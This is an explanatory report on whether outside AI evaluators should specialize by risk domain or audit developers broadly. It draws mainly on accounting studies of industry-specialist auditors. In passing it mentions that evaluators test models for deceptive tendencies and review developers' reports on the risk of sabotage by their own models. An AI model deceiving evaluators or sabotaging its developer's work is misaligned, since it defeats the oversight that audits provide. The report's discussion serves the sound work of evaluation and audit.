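# Should third-party AI evaluators specialize by domain or audit broadly?

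## What do outside AI evaluators do, and how can they specialize?

A third-party AI evaluator is a separate organization that measures or checks an AI developer's models, systems or practices. Some evaluators test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Others read a company's internal records to see whether it keeps its public safety promises. Evaluators include non-profit research groups, commercial security firms and government institutes, and accountants have begun to offer similar services.

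A company that hires an AI evaluator has to choose between one with expertise in a single type of risk and one that looks at the company's risks as a whole. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reported that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the companies' agreement with the White House doesn't define who qualifies. (Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assurance, and so has a commercial interest in the definition.) A company could apparently keep its promise by hiring virologists, hackers, or an accounting firm that has never tested a model.

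### Evaluation, verification, assessment and audit

Part of the difficulty is that people use several words for this work interchangeably. The six companies promised to bring in an external "auditor or evaluator" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), but auditors and evaluators can do quite different jobs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal with more than forty authors from evaluators, universities and policy institutes, offers usable definitions.

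Evaluation is any activity that measures or analyzes the properties of an AI model or system, or of the organization that runs it. Testers who ask a model 200 questions about laboratory virology and count the correct answers are evaluating it, even if they have no claim to check and no pass mark.

Verification means checking whether a particular claim is true. For example, if a developer states how much computing power it used to train a model, an outsider can verify the figure by comparing it with the developer's own logs.

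The term "assessment" covers evaluation, verification or both, whether the work is rigorous or informal, and with or without access to confidential information. For example, a university group assesses a developer when it tries out the developer's public chatbot and compares the chatbot's behavior with the developer's published safety policy.

An audit is a more demanding kind of assessment. A qualified party systematically examines an organization's activities, records, technology and claims, then assures others that the organization's information is accurate or that it meets some standard. Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as an audit of a leading developer's safety and security that relies on deep access to non-public information. They write that frontier AI auditing in this full sense does not exist yet, but they cite an early example, in which METR, a non-profit evaluator,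 reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's own models. Some of Brundage's co-authors work at METR, so the people calling this review an audit include colleagues of those who did it. They place the review at the lowest of their four proposed levels of assurance, where an audit takes a few weeks to a few months and concentrates on one system. At the highest level, which nobody can yet reach, auditors would be able to catch a company that was actively trying to deceive them.

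These distinctions affect how much an evaluator has to know. An evaluator can run the virology test well while knowing little beyond virology and some test design. Giving assurance about a whole company requires knowing at least which subjects matter there and whether anyone competent has examined each one.

### What a financial auditor does

Most of the evidence on specialist auditors comes from accounting. A company's managers prepare financial statements showing what the company owns, what it owes and how much it earned. An outside auditor then examines records the public never sees, tests a sample of transactions and looks at the company's internal controls, which are routines that prevent or catch mistakes, such as requiring two signatures on a large payment. Finally, the auditor gives an opinion on whether readers can rely on the statements.

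The auditor is looking for misstatements, meaning errors or fraud in the accounts. Suppose a manufacturer ships goods in January but records the sale in December, making its revenue for the old year too high. If a clerk misread a date, the misstatement is an error. If a manager moved the sale to hit an annual target, it is fraud, which is harder to find because somebody is hiding it. Accountants call a misstatement material when it is large enough to affect readers' decisions. One misdated sale of $500 would not normally be material in a company with revenue of $1 billion, but a few hundred large ones might turn a loss into a profit.

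Even a good audit provides only "reasonable assurance", a high but limited degree of confidence, while much of the public believes that a clean audit rules out fraud. Brundage and colleagues describe this mismatch as a persistent problem for the auditing profession and judge that audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud.

AI evaluation resembles financial auditing fairly closely. A developer typically publishes a system card describing a new model's abilities and risks. Brundage and colleagues treat this card as the counterpart of a financial statement. The developer's safety and security measures correspond to internal controls. In both fields, an outsider examines confidential material to tell the public whether a company's account of itself is credible.

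Unlike AI evaluation, accounting has a long record. For decades, listed companies have published annual accounts along with the name of their audit firm. A company that later finds its accounts were materially wrong issues a formal correction, called a restatement. Researchers can therefore compare specialist and generalist auditors by their fees and by what happened to their clients' accounts. Researchers have also given practicing auditors test cases with planted errors and counted how many the specialists and generalists each found.

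Nobody could run the same comparisons on AI evaluators today. Developers and evaluators mostly work under confidential contracts, and Brundage and colleagues found that developers sometimes publish a system card without naming the evaluators they used. Developers also have no routine process for formally correcting safety claims that turn out to be false, so a researcher would have trouble even counting the failures.

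### Four ways to specialize

"Specialist" can mean at least four things, which are easiest to see in the example of one company. Larkfield, a hypothetical developer, trains a general-purpose model and sells access to it. Hospitals use the model to summarize patients' notes, employers use it to sort job applications, and a bank uses it to answer customers' questions. Larkfield also keeps a stronger model for its own engineers. In its published safety policy, Larkfield promises that no model will go on sale until the head of safety has signed a release form.

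An evaluator can specialize by **the client's industry**. This is the usual meaning in accounting, where an industry specialist is an auditor with unusual experience of one industry. Researchers usually identify specialists by their share of that industry's audits. A firm that audits a third of a country's banks has seen many ways of estimating how many loans will go bad, and should notice when one bank's estimate is odd. The counterpart for Larkfield is an evaluator that works only for AI developers, while a firm that also works for airlines and supermarkets is a generalist in this sense. The specialist knows how other developers store their models and how long they test before a release, so it can tell when Larkfield is less careful than they are. Brundage and colleagues expect this kind of benefit from auditors who see several developers from the inside.

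Evaluators can specialize by **risk domain**, a field of possible harm with its own expertise, such as biology, cybersecurity or loss of control (AI systems acting in ways that people cannot monitor or correct). Larkfield might pay a biosecurity laboratory to run a dangerous-capability test, which checks whether a model could give serious help with something very harmful, or do it unaided. The laboratory's scientists ask the model to troubleshoot a failed experiment and judge whether its advice would work. They do not assess whether a thief could copy the model out of Larkfield's data center. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by AI systems, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. Biological weapons are one form of misuse, alongside cyberattack, fraud and disinformation.

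Evaluators can specialize by the setting in which AI is used, such as health, hiring or finance. A model that does well on general tests may still omit a drug allergy from a patient's summary, and an evaluator who knows hospitals is more likely to check for that. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* describes policy proposals that range from checks on simple systems with one well-defined use to tests of complex systems with many. The same organization cites New York City's 2021 law requiring audits of AI hiring tools as a warning, because the law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior meaningfully.

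Brundage and colleagues distinguish checks on particular uses of AI from audits of the developer, and argue that both are necessary. They also think an audit of a business built on somebody else's model is fully credible only if someone has audited the model. An evaluator who specializes in hospitals and is assessing Larkfield's note-summarizer therefore depends on an audit of the underlying model, which that evaluator probably cannot do.

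Evaluators can specialize by **type of work**. Some test models, while others examine governance and controls, including who makes decisions at the company, what its rules are and whether its staff follow them. Desai makes a similar distinction between technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how people attack them, and assurance professionals, who know how to judge controls and evidence. In Desai's view, neither background is enough to assess everything. At Larkfield, an examiner of controls would compare the date of each signature on the release forms with the date the model went on sale, and would interview engineers about what happened the last time a test went badly. Neither task requires putting questions to the model. According to Brundage and colleagues, outside assessments up to the end of 2025 dealt mainly with what models can do and, increasingly, with tendencies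 such as deception, while few evaluators looked at governance or safety culture.

Suppose Larkfield hires four evaluators. Each is narrow on some of these scales and broad on others.

| Evaluator | Clients | Risk domains | Settings of use | Type of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-only testing group | Narrow: AI developers | Broad: biology, cyber, loss of control | Broad: the model in general | Narrow: tests of models |
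| Biosecurity laboratory | Broad: drug makers, governments, AI developers | Narrow: biology | Broad: the model in general | Narrow: tests of models |
| Hospital-software assessor | Broad: hospitals, software companies, insurers | Broad: wrong advice, leaked records, bias | Narrow: health care | Broad: tests and staff procedures |
| Accounting firm | Broad: banks, airlines, AI developers | Broad: whatever the safety policy covers | Broad: the company in general | Narrow: governance and controls |

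An accounting researcher would call a group that tests only AI a specialist, while a virologist would call it a generalist, and both would be right. Experts in AI auditing also mix different kinds of specialty. Brundage and colleagues suggest that individual auditors could earn specialty endorsements, and their list includes both capability evaluation, which is a type of work, and biosecurity, which is a risk domain. Mixing the two does little harm in a list of qualifications, but it can do more harm when someone applies a finding from accounting to AI, because accounting studies of specialists are mostly about the client's industry, while the debate over AI evaluators is mostly about risk domains and types of work.

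### The case for depth and the case for breadth

People who favor depth argue that the faults that matter are often subtle. Suppose Larkfield's model writes a fluent laboratory protocol that contains one fatal mistake. A generalist who misses the mistake may report a dangerous ability that the model does not have. A worse error is to report that a protocol is useless because it leaves out a step that any trained technician would fill in. Brundage and colleagues hold that work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons calls for deep knowledge of those subjects as well as expertise in AI. They also warn, citing aviation, that overseers who lose their own technical expertise risk approving whatever they are given. Before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, the US regulator had delegated so much that Boeing certified 96% of the aircraft's parts itself, though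 that case involves conflicts of interest at least as much as knowledge. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, argued in an interview for Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an audit team needs an expert to match every role on the development team, because a role with no counterpart goes unaudited. This would require depth from each member and a good deal of breadth from the team as a whole.

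People who favor broad audits worry that specialists will miss risks outside their domains. Larkfield's model could pass the biologists' and the hospital assessor's tests while nobody asked about the stronger model that the company's engineers use every day. Or a thief could steal the model and run it without the safeguards that the testers had approved. Brundage and colleagues argue that risk arises from how a company's models, computing hardware and governance interact, so an auditor can assess one part correctly and still misjudge the company. Desai notes that customers may also take a favorable report with a narrow scope for an endorsement of the whole system. Another argument for breadth is economic. In consumer product testing, new laboratories open every year to deal with niche hazards, but a handful of large organizations that cover many kinds of product dominate the business. They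 can share laboratories, field engineers and the work of maintaining accreditations across products. However, this is evidence about costs more than about how many faults a broad organization finds, and the large testing companies also employ many narrow experts.

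## Do specialist auditors find more errors planted in test cases?

To build a test case, a researcher invents a company and writes its audit working papers, which record what auditors tested and concluded. The researcher plants errors in the papers and counts how many each auditor finds.

These experiments give the clearest evidence on detection because the researcher knows the right answer. In a real audit nobody does, so when an auditor reports no problems, outsiders can't tell whether the accounts were correct or the auditor missed something. An experimenter can also give every auditor the same file. Real companies choose their auditors, so if a specialist's clients have better accounts, researchers have to work out whether this is because of the specialist or because orderly companies tend to hire specialists.

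Several of the experiments compare "matched" with "mismatched" specialists, such as a banking auditor and a hospital auditor who both review a bank's file. Both are experienced specialists, so a difference in their results probably comes from knowledge of banks. But a hospital auditor isn't a generalist, so this comparison doesn't settle whether to choose a specialist or a generalist. An auditor who has worked on banks, hospitals and airlines might well do better on the bank's file than one who has worked only on hospitals.

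### Mechanical and conceptual errors

A **mechanical error** is a slip in carrying out the work. For example, a junior auditor checking a bank's loans might add up a column wrongly, copy a balance from the wrong year, or test 40 loans when the plan called for 60. A reviewer can find any of these errors by comparing parts of the file with each other, which takes patience but little knowledge of banking.

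A **conceptual error** is faulty reasoning about the business. The same junior might accept the bank's estimate that 2% of its loans will go bad because 2% went bad last year, even though the largest employer in town has just closed. Every figure in the file adds up, so a reviewer has to know what makes people stop repaying their loans to catch the error.

At audit firms, staff auditors do much of the testing, a senior reviews it, a manager reviews it again, and a partner signs the opinion. People at different levels seem to catch different kinds of errors. *Reviewing the literature on audit teams* (Cameran, Ditillo and Pettinicchio, 2026) cites a 1999 finding by Harding and Trotman that seniors identified conceptual errors more accurately than staff auditors, while the staff were better at identifying mechanical ones.

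*Error detection by industry-specialized teams during sequential audit review* (Owhoso, Messier and Lynch, 2002), the best-known experiment on industry specialists, tested higher-ranking auditors. Seniors and managers looked for errors both inside and outside the industry in which they specialized. Some worked as real teams, and others worked alone. Owhoso, Messier and Lynch then combined the results of those who had worked alone into nominal teams, which existed only on paper. Each nominal team was credited with the errors that its senior and its manager had found separately.

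Within their own industry, seniors found more of the mechanical errors and managers found more of the conceptual ones. Because each caught errors the other missed, a senior and a manager together did better than either alone. The paper teams found more mechanical errors than the real teams, but not more conceptual ones. Working together apparently made people miss mechanical errors they would have caught on their own. Perhaps managers don't check the sums when they know a senior has already been through the file.

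Outside their own industry, the auditors were not effective at finding errors, and the division between the ranks disappeared. Real teams now did worse than the paper teams on both kinds of error.

Seniority did not make up for being in the wrong industry. Managers may lose their advantage on conceptual errors there because it depends on knowing how a particular kind of business works. It is harder to explain why unfamiliarity should hurt anyone's search for slips, since addition works the same way in a bank and a hospital. A reviewer who is struggling to understand the file may have less attention left for checking it. Some slips may also be obvious only to people who know what a normal figure looks like. A banking auditor will notice an interest rate with its decimal point in the wrong place, but an outsider might miss it.

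### What two reviewers find together

A hypothetical example shows how much a second reviewer can add. Suppose reviewer A finds 60% of mechanical errors and 30% of conceptual errors, while reviewer B finds 30% of mechanical errors and 60% of conceptual errors. Suppose also that B's chance of missing an error doesn't depend on whether A missed it. A misses 40% of the mechanical errors and B misses 70% of those, so both miss 28% (0.4 × 0.7) and together they find 72%. They also find 72% of the conceptual errors, since the same rates apply with the reviewers swapped.

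If a second reviewer just like A replaced B, the pair would miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of mechanical errors and 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of conceptual ones.

| Reviewers (invented figures) | Mechanical errors found | Conceptual errors found | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 60% | 30% | 45% |
| B alone | 30% | 60% | 45% |
| A and B | 72% | 72% | 72% |
| Two reviewers like A | 84% | 51% | 67.5% |

The average assumes that the file contains equal numbers of each kind of error, and it puts the mixed pair 4.5 percentage points ahead. In general, if one reviewer finds a share *p* of the first kind and *q* of the second, and the partner finds *q* of the first and *p* of the second, the mixed pair beats two identical reviewers by (*p* − *q*)²/2. Here that is 0.3²/2, or 0.045. Because the difference between *p* and *q* is squared, the benefit grows quickly as the reviewers become more different. With detection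 rates of 80% and 10%, the mixed pair would be 24.5 points ahead.

An average can also be the wrong measure, because the best pair depends on which errors do the most damage. The mixed pair finds 72% of conceptual errors and the two As find only 51%, which is a big difference if conceptual errors are the ones that make companies fail. But if only conceptual errors mattered, two Bs would be the best choice, since they would find 84% of them.

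Assuming independence probably overstates how many errors both pairs would find, especially the identical pair. Some errors are hard for everyone, and two people with the same training are likely to miss the same ones. If two As found exactly the same errors, their average would stay at 45%. A and B would still find at least 60% of each kind, however much their findings overlapped, because each finds that share of one kind alone. Overlap therefore strengthens the case for hiring people who differ.

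Owhoso and colleagues' results for auditors working outside their own industry suggest a limit to this reasoning. Suppose that moving A and B to an unfamiliar industry halves all their detection rates (another invented figure). Together they would then find 1 − 0.7 × 0.85 = 40.5% of each kind of error, while either of them working alone in a familiar industry averages 45%. If the loss is that large, adding a second auditor doesn't make up for it.

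### Narrow knowledge and narrow instructions

It seems natural to tell each auditor to look only for the kind of error they are good at finding. Auditing guidance in the 1990s recommended roughly this, with seniors concentrating on mechanical errors and managers on conceptual ones.

Bamber and Ramsay (1997), in *An Investigation of the Effects of Specialization in Audit Workpaper Review*, tested specialized review with 35 managers and 39 seniors, who reviewed a realistic set of working papers. Half of them looked for one kind of error, and the other half looked for everything. The specialized reviewers were significantly less accurate. In *Research Summary 13*, which summarizes their follow-up work on efficiency, Bamber and Ramsay (2001) reported that both seniors and managers took longer on average when they did the specialized review. Seniors and managers combined did better than either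 rank separately, as in the later experiment by Owhoso and colleagues.

The two experiments are compatible because they concern different kinds of specialization. Owhoso and colleagues varied what reviewers knew about the industry, while Bamber and Ramsay varied what reviewers were told to look for. Knowing a lot about banks helps when reviewing a bank's file, but looking for only one kind of error seems to hurt, possibly because errors of one kind provide clues to the other. For example, a total that doesn't add up may be the first sign that somebody has misunderstood a contract. An organization can hire an industry specialist and still ask them to look for both kinds of error.

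### What specialists know

Counting the errors auditors find shows that industry knowledge helps, but not what that knowledge is. *What do industry-specialist auditors know?* (Solomon, Shields and Whittington, 1999) is an early and much-cited attempt to describe it. Later researchers cite the paper as evidence that specialists gain industry-specific knowledge through training and on the job, and that this knowledge improves their work. A banking auditor, for example, might know which figures in a bank's accounts normally rise and fall together, and which innocent events could explain an unusual figure.

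The value of specialist knowledge seems to depend on the industry. *Auditor performance variation* (Dowling and Moroney, 2008) compared specialists with non-specialists who had matching industry experience, in one regulated industry and one unregulated one. On industry-specific tasks, specializing helped significantly more in the regulated industry than in the unregulated one. This may be because regulation creates detailed rules that outsiders have no reason to learn.

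Hammersley (2003), in *Pattern Identification and Industry-Specialist Auditors*, studied how specialists put clues together. Some misstatements leave several traces, each of which looks innocent alone. For example, a manufacturer's sales might jump in the last week of December, its customers might return unusually many goods in January, and its distributors might have just rented extra warehouse space. Together, these suggest that the manufacturer inflated the year's sales by shipping goods nobody had ordered. On a real audit, one person may see the sales figures while a colleague sees the returns, so it helps to recognize a pattern from only part of it.

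Hammersley planted a misstatement in a case and gave auditors either all the clues or only some. Matched specialists could fill in the missing part of an incomplete pattern, while mismatched specialists didn't see what even the complete pattern meant. In the 2006 journal version, Hammersley also reports that both groups raised their estimate of the risk when they saw an incomplete pattern. Matched specialists then proposed tests well suited to detecting the planted misstatement. Mismatched specialists seem to have sensed that something was wrong without knowing where to look, since their tests weren't aimed at that misstatement.

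This failure is easy to underestimate because an auditor who feels uneasy and orders extra tests looks diligent, and the audit file shows the additional work. Unless one of the tests happens to find the problem, that work mostly creates unearned confidence.

In one study, specialists also rated risks differently from other auditors. Taylor (2000), in *The Effects of Industry Specialization on Auditors' Inherent Risk Assessments*, asked banking specialists and equally experienced auditors from other fields to rate a hypothetical bank's inherent risk, meaning how likely an account is to be misstated before anyone considers the company's controls. For the bank's loans, the non-specialists gave significantly higher ratings than the specialists on every aspect except whether the loans were correctly valued. The gap was smaller for property and equipment, which most companies have. The non-specialists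 were also less confident in their ratings.

Taylor's case had no planted errors, so a higher risk rating isn't necessarily a worse one. The outsiders may have been sensibly cautious about an industry they didn't know. But audit hours are limited, and an auditor who rates nearly everything as risky has little basis for deciding where to spend them.

Low (2001), in *Coping With Identified Budgetary Time Constraints*, studied what auditors do when too few hours are budgeted. Auditors working in their own industry were better than those working outside it at telling high risks from low ones. They also revised the audit plan and its budget more appropriately, and their responses to the shortage fit the risks they had identified more closely. In a hypothetical bank audit that must be cut by 50 hours, a banking auditor might take them all from property and equipment and leave the hours for loans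 unchanged, while a hospital auditor might cut every area by a tenth. A version published in 2004 is usually cited for finding that industry knowledge improves risk assessments and affects which tests auditors choose.

The work of Hammersley and Low suggests that specialists also have an advantage in deciding what to examine, which a simple count of errors does not measure. In most planted-error experiments, reviewers receive a finished file and only have to read it. On a real audit, somebody must first choose what to test, and reviewers cannot catch an error in an untested area because it will not appear in the file.

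### Experience of the industry or of the task?

Someone who has audited banks for ten years has learned about banks, but has also practiced particular tasks, such as judging whether a borrower can repay. The experiments described so far can't easily separate the effects of industry experience and task experience. Moroney and Carey (2011) tried to separate them in *Industry- versus task-based experience and auditor Performance* by studying non-specialists, who perform the same tasks in several industries. Industry experience affected their performance more than task experience did, and the gains from industry experience came quickly and then leveled out.

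The speed of those gains supports auditing broadly. If most of the benefit comes early, an auditor could reach a useful standard in several industries without spending a career in any of them. However, non-specialists' gains on one experimental task may level out well below a specialist's standard.

An older experiment found more benefit from task experience. Thibodeau (1997), in *The Development of Knowledge Structures That Transfer Across Audit Domains*, asked 60 auditors to judge whether there was "substantial doubt" that each of four companies could stay in business. Some of the auditors worked in financial services and had experience of reviewing loans, while the others worked in manufacturing and had none. Two of the companies were manufacturers and two were in an industry new to both groups. In the new industry, the auditors with loan experience were more accurate. On the manufacturers,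 there was no statistical difference between the groups, so the manufacturing auditors had no measurable advantage in their own industry.

The likely reason is that the two tasks are so similar. Deciding whether a borrower will repay and deciding whether a company will survive both require judging whether enough cash will arrive in time, so practice at one should help with the other in any industry. The experiment also had only 60 participants, so it may have been too small to detect a difference on the manufacturers. Still, Thibodeau's result is a reason to doubt that expertise should always be divided by industry. For a task that works much the same way everywhere, an auditor who has done it many times may be a better choice than one who knows the industry.

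Practice at basic tasks appears to help with mechanical errors too. In *The Effect of Off-Site Audit Work on the Judgment Quality*, Carrasco (2016) used accounting students in place of staff auditors. Students who first prepared some basic audit tests later found more planted mechanical errors when reviewing a file than students who had only done reviewing.

### How far to trust the experiments

The samples are small. Bamber and Ramsay had 74 participants and Thibodeau had 60, so dividing them by rank or type of review leaves a few dozen people or fewer in each group. The 74 also all came from one accounting firm, whose training may have influenced the results. Experiments of this size are better at showing that a difference exists than at measuring how large it is. The measured difference also depends on which errors the researcher planted, because banking specialists will have a larger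 advantage with subtle banking errors than with bad addition. A detection rate from one experiment is therefore a poor guide to the rate in a real audit.

Paper cases remove much of what makes auditing difficult. Participants receive a tidy file, probably guess that it contains errors, and finish in one sitting. A real auditor may have to stay alert through hundreds of pages with nothing wrong in them. Social conditions also affect how many errors people find. Carrasco found that participants caught more planted errors when a high-ranking auditor was in the room, especially if they had prepared tests beforehand. The pressures of a real audit could change the results too.

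The experiments don't include a client, so an auditor who finds an error only has to write it down. In practice, the auditor has to raise it with a manager who may be angry or have a plausible explanation, and whose company pays the auditor's fee. A specialist who spots more errors might also be more willing to accept the industry's usual excuses for them. This is one reason to look at real company accounts as well, where the evidence for specialists is much weaker. Minutti-Meza (2010), in *Does Auditor Industry Specialization Improve Audit Quality?*, found no significant difference between specialists and other auditors after matching similar clients, but still accepts the experimental evidence that industry knowledge can help.

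Audit firms may also misjudge which staff will catch which errors. Messier, Owhoso and Rakovski (2008), in *Can Audit Partners Predict Subordinates' Ability to Detect Errors?*, asked partners to predict which planted errors managers and seniors would find, and compared the predictions with what the managers and seniors had found. The partners were significantly overconfident about their subordinates. Their predictions were less accurate for conceptual errors, which take the most understanding of the business to detect, than for mechanical ones.

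Finally, most of the experiments are between 15 and 30 years old, and software now does much of the checking that seniors once did by hand. Cameran and colleagues expect data analysis and machine learning to reduce mechanical errors sharply, which would make the lower levels of review less important and the ability to spot conceptual errors more important. If they are right, the old result that matters most today is that managers were good at finding conceptual errors in their own industry but lost their advantage outside it. But nobody has yet rerun the experiment with auditors who can ask an AI model to explain an unfamiliar industry, which might narrow the gap between matched and mismatched specialists.

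## Do companies audited by industry specialists misstate their accounts less often?

Newer data on individual auditors suggest that industry specialists' clients misstate their accounts somewhat less often, at least when the audit is difficult, although specialists did worse in one industry. Early studies of real companies seemed to show a larger benefit, but Minutti-Meza showed that most of it came from specialists having larger clients, whose accounts tend to look cleaner whoever audits them. Some benefit would be expected, because auditors find more planted errors when they work in their own industry.

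Researchers who work with real accounts cannot directly observe expertise or audit quality, so they use stand-ins for both. Much of the disagreement between studies comes from using different stand-ins.

### Who counts as a specialist?

Researchers usually use market share as a proxy for an audit firm's expertise in an industry. They divide the total assets of the firm's clients in that industry by the total assets of all companies in it. Some use clients' sales, audit fees or the number of clients instead of assets.

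Suppose an industry consists of 20 supermarket chains with combined assets of $100 billion, and four firms audit them.

| Audit firm | Number of clients | Clients' total assets | Share by assets | Share by number of clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | $40 billion | 40% | 10% |
| B | 6 | $25 billion | 25% | 30% |
| C | 4 | $20 billion | 20% | 20% |
| D | 8 | $15 billion | 15% | 40% |

Which of these firms is a specialist depends on the rule. Minutti-Meza's main rule selects the firm with the largest share if it leads its nearest rival by more than 10%, so only A qualifies. Krishnan (2003) accepted any firm with a share of at least 15%, so all four would qualify. Balsam, Krishnan and Yang (2003), in *Auditor industry specialization and earnings quality*, used six measures. One selects the top three firms (A, B and C), and another selects the firm with the most clients (D).

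Firm D audits four times as many supermarkets as A and may well know more about them, but it counts as a non-specialist under the main rule because its clients are small. The label can also change when a single client switches auditors. If one of A's two chains, with assets of $20 billion, moves to B, then B's share rises to 45% and A's falls to 20%. B becomes the specialist, even if nobody there has learned anything more about supermarkets.

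This problem also occurs in real data. *Audit Partner Industry Specialization and Audit Quality* (García-Blandón and Argilés-Bosch, 2018) reports that Audousset-Coulier, Jeny and Jiang (2016) found that different measures classify the same auditors inconsistently. In the 2018 paper's own Spanish data, being one of an industry's top two auditors by market share did not correlate significantly with being the one with the most clients.

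Researchers can calculate market share for a whole audit firm, for its office in one city, or for the partner who leads the audit. In Minutti-Meza's American data, national specialists audited about 11% of the company-years (one company in one year), while city specialists audited about 34%. City specialists are more common partly because local markets are small. If only three listed supermarket chains have auditors in Denver, an office might lead that market with one client.

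### How do researchers judge an audit they cannot see?

An audit-quality proxy is a measurable stand-in for how good an audit was. The most common one is **discretionary accruals**, the part of reported profit that depends on managers' estimates and that a statistical model can't explain.

Accruals are the gap between profit and cash. Suppose a company with assets of $100 million reports a profit of $10 million but took in only $7 million in cash from its operations. The other $3 million might be goods that customers have received but not yet paid for. Some gap is normal, and a researcher estimates how much by looking at other companies in the same industry and year. The version that Minutti-Meza used is

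accruals = α + β₁ × (change in revenue) + β₂ × (property and equipment) + β₃ × (return on assets) + ε

where every quantity is a fraction of the company's total assets. If the model predicts accruals of $1 million for this company, the unexplained part, ε, is $2 million, or 2% of assets. Researchers usually ignore whether ε is positive or negative, because managers sometimes understate profit in a good year to have something in reserve for a bad one.

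A large ε doesn't prove that the accounts are misstated. The company may have delivered an unusually big order in December. The measure also often misses manipulation. Minutti-Meza cites a test by Stubben (2010), who artificially inflated real accounts by manipulating revenue and expenses by 1%. The standard model detected the manipulation in 11.6% of the samples, and a model that concentrates on revenue detected it in 23.6%.

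Restatements are more direct evidence of misstatement, but someone has to find the error first, so a company with a poor auditor and no outside scrutiny may never restate. Fraud cases have the same weakness and are rarer.

Another proxy is the going-concern opinion, in which the auditor warns that a client may not survive the coming year. Clients hate these warnings, so researchers treat an auditor's willingness to give them to struggling companies as a sign of independence. But *Does Engagement Partner Perceived Expertise Matter?* (Aobdia, Siddiqui and Vinelli, 2016) excludes going-concern opinions because earlier work had cast doubt on them as a measure of quality.

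### The studies that favored specialists

Balsam and colleagues compared clients of specialists with clients of other auditors. They included only companies audited by the six (later five) largest accounting firms, so that an auditor's famous name couldn't explain any difference. Specialists' clients had lower discretionary accruals. Their share prices also reacted more strongly to surprises in reported profit, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more. Krishnan also found lower discretionary accruals. Reichelt and Wang (2010) found them for specialists at both national and city level, and found that city specialists gave more going-concern opinions.

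Minutti-Meza puts the average difference in these three studies at between 0.3% and 2.0% of the client's assets, or $3 million to $20 million for a company with assets of $1 billion. In his own sample, discretionary accruals averaged 6.8% of assets, so the difference ranges from less than a twentieth to more than a quarter of that average.

The pattern also appeared outside the United States. *Legal Systems and Earnings Quality* (Tan and Lim, 2005) reported lower discretionary accruals among specialists' clients in data from 28 countries for 1993 to 2003. *Do industry specialist auditors enhance accounting quality in the EU?* (Lopez, Schuldt and Vega, 2022) found that clients of specialists within a single EU country seemed to have better accounts than clients of non-specialists, both before and after the EU made international accounting standards mandatory. One exception was a 2008 study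 by Lim and Tan, who found no significant link between specialists and discretionary accruals until they took account of what clients paid their auditors for other services.

Investors also seem to have valued specialists. Knechel, Naiker and Pacheco (2007) studied 318 companies that changed auditors between 2000 and 2003. Shares in companies that moved from a non-specialist to a specialist rose about 2.5% more than expected around the date of the change. The rise reflects what investors thought a specialist was worth, and they can't see the audit either.

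Fewer studies use fraud or restatements. García-Blandón and Argilés-Bosch cite one based on reported fraud, Carcello and Nagy (2004), and list it in a literature that mostly favors specialists. Chin and Chi (2009) found that Taiwanese companies were less likely to restate their accounts if a specialist partner had led the audit. This is one of the most direct findings in the specialists' favor, but client selection could also explain it. Hsieh and Lin (2015) found that specialist partners are less likely to accept risky clients. If specialists turn away the companies most likely to restate, their clients will restate less often even if the specialists find no more errors than other auditors.

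### Why large clients make an auditor look good

Under most of these measures, an audit firm becomes a specialist by having large clients. Large companies also have lower discretionary accruals. When Minutti-Meza ranked audit firms by their market share in each industry, the ranks with larger clients also had lower discretionary accruals, almost without exception. The table shows four of his eight ranks.

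| Auditor's rank in the industry | Company-years | Average client assets | Average discretionary accruals (share of assets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14,759 | $3,444 million | 5.5% |
| 3 | 11,659 | $1,941 million | 6.1% |
| 5 | 7,254 | $676 million | 7.0% |
| 8 | 1,921 | $75 million | 8.7% |

Top-ranked auditors might be reducing their clients' accruals, but client size could also explain the differences in the table. One late payment can noticeably change a small company's accruals, whereas a large company has thousands of customers, whose early and late payments mostly cancel out. The lower-ranked auditors' clients were also less profitable, and companies losing money tend to have erratic accounts.

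Differences in client size can make one audit firm look better than another that is equally good. Suppose discretionary accruals average 5% of assets at large companies and 8% at small ones, whichever of two firms audits them. If 80% of the first firm's clients are large, its clients average 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 8% = 5.6%. If only 20% of the second firm's clients are large, its clients average 7.4%. The first firm's average is 1.8 percentage points lower, but a company would not reduce its accruals by switching to that firm.

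The earlier researchers knew about this problem and included client size in their regressions, which estimate the auditor's effect while holding other factors constant. But they assumed a straight-line relationship between accruals and size (usually the logarithm of size). If the true relationship is a curve, the line predicts accruals that are too high for companies of some sizes and too low for others. When specialists' clients are concentrated at sizes where the predictions are too high, the gap between predicted and actual accruals looks like an effect of the specialist auditor. This error grows as the two groups of clients differ more in size.

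### Minutti-Meza's tests

Minutti-Meza first reproduced the usual result. His sample excluded banks and other financial companies, and covered 75,188 company-years from 1988 to 2008 for the national measure and 23,307 from 2000 to 2008 for the city measure. After the standard statistical adjustments, specialists' clients had discretionary accruals 0.26 to 0.37 points lower than other companies'. He then tested whether he could make this difference disappear.

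For each company with a specialist auditor, Minutti-Meza looked for a similar company with a non-specialist. The two had to be in the same industry, end their financial year in the same month and have total assets within 50% of each other. If several companies qualified, he picked the one whose monthly share returns had moved most closely with the first company's over the previous four years. The idea is that investors treat two companies as similar if the same news moves both their share prices.

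Before matching, discretionary accruals averaged 5.3% of assets for clients of national specialists and 7.0% for clients of other auditors. In the 5,479 matched pairs, both groups averaged 5.4%. When specialists were defined by city, matching reduced the gap from 2.8 points to 0.2, and it was no longer significant after adjusting for the remaining differences between the paired companies. There was also no significant difference in the revenue-based measure or in going-concern opinions.

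Going-concern opinions show why matching is necessary. Before matching, national specialists gave these warnings to 4.3% of their clients, and other auditors gave them to 10.2%. The specialists' clients were healthier and needed fewer warnings, so the gap doesn't show that specialists were more reluctant to give them.

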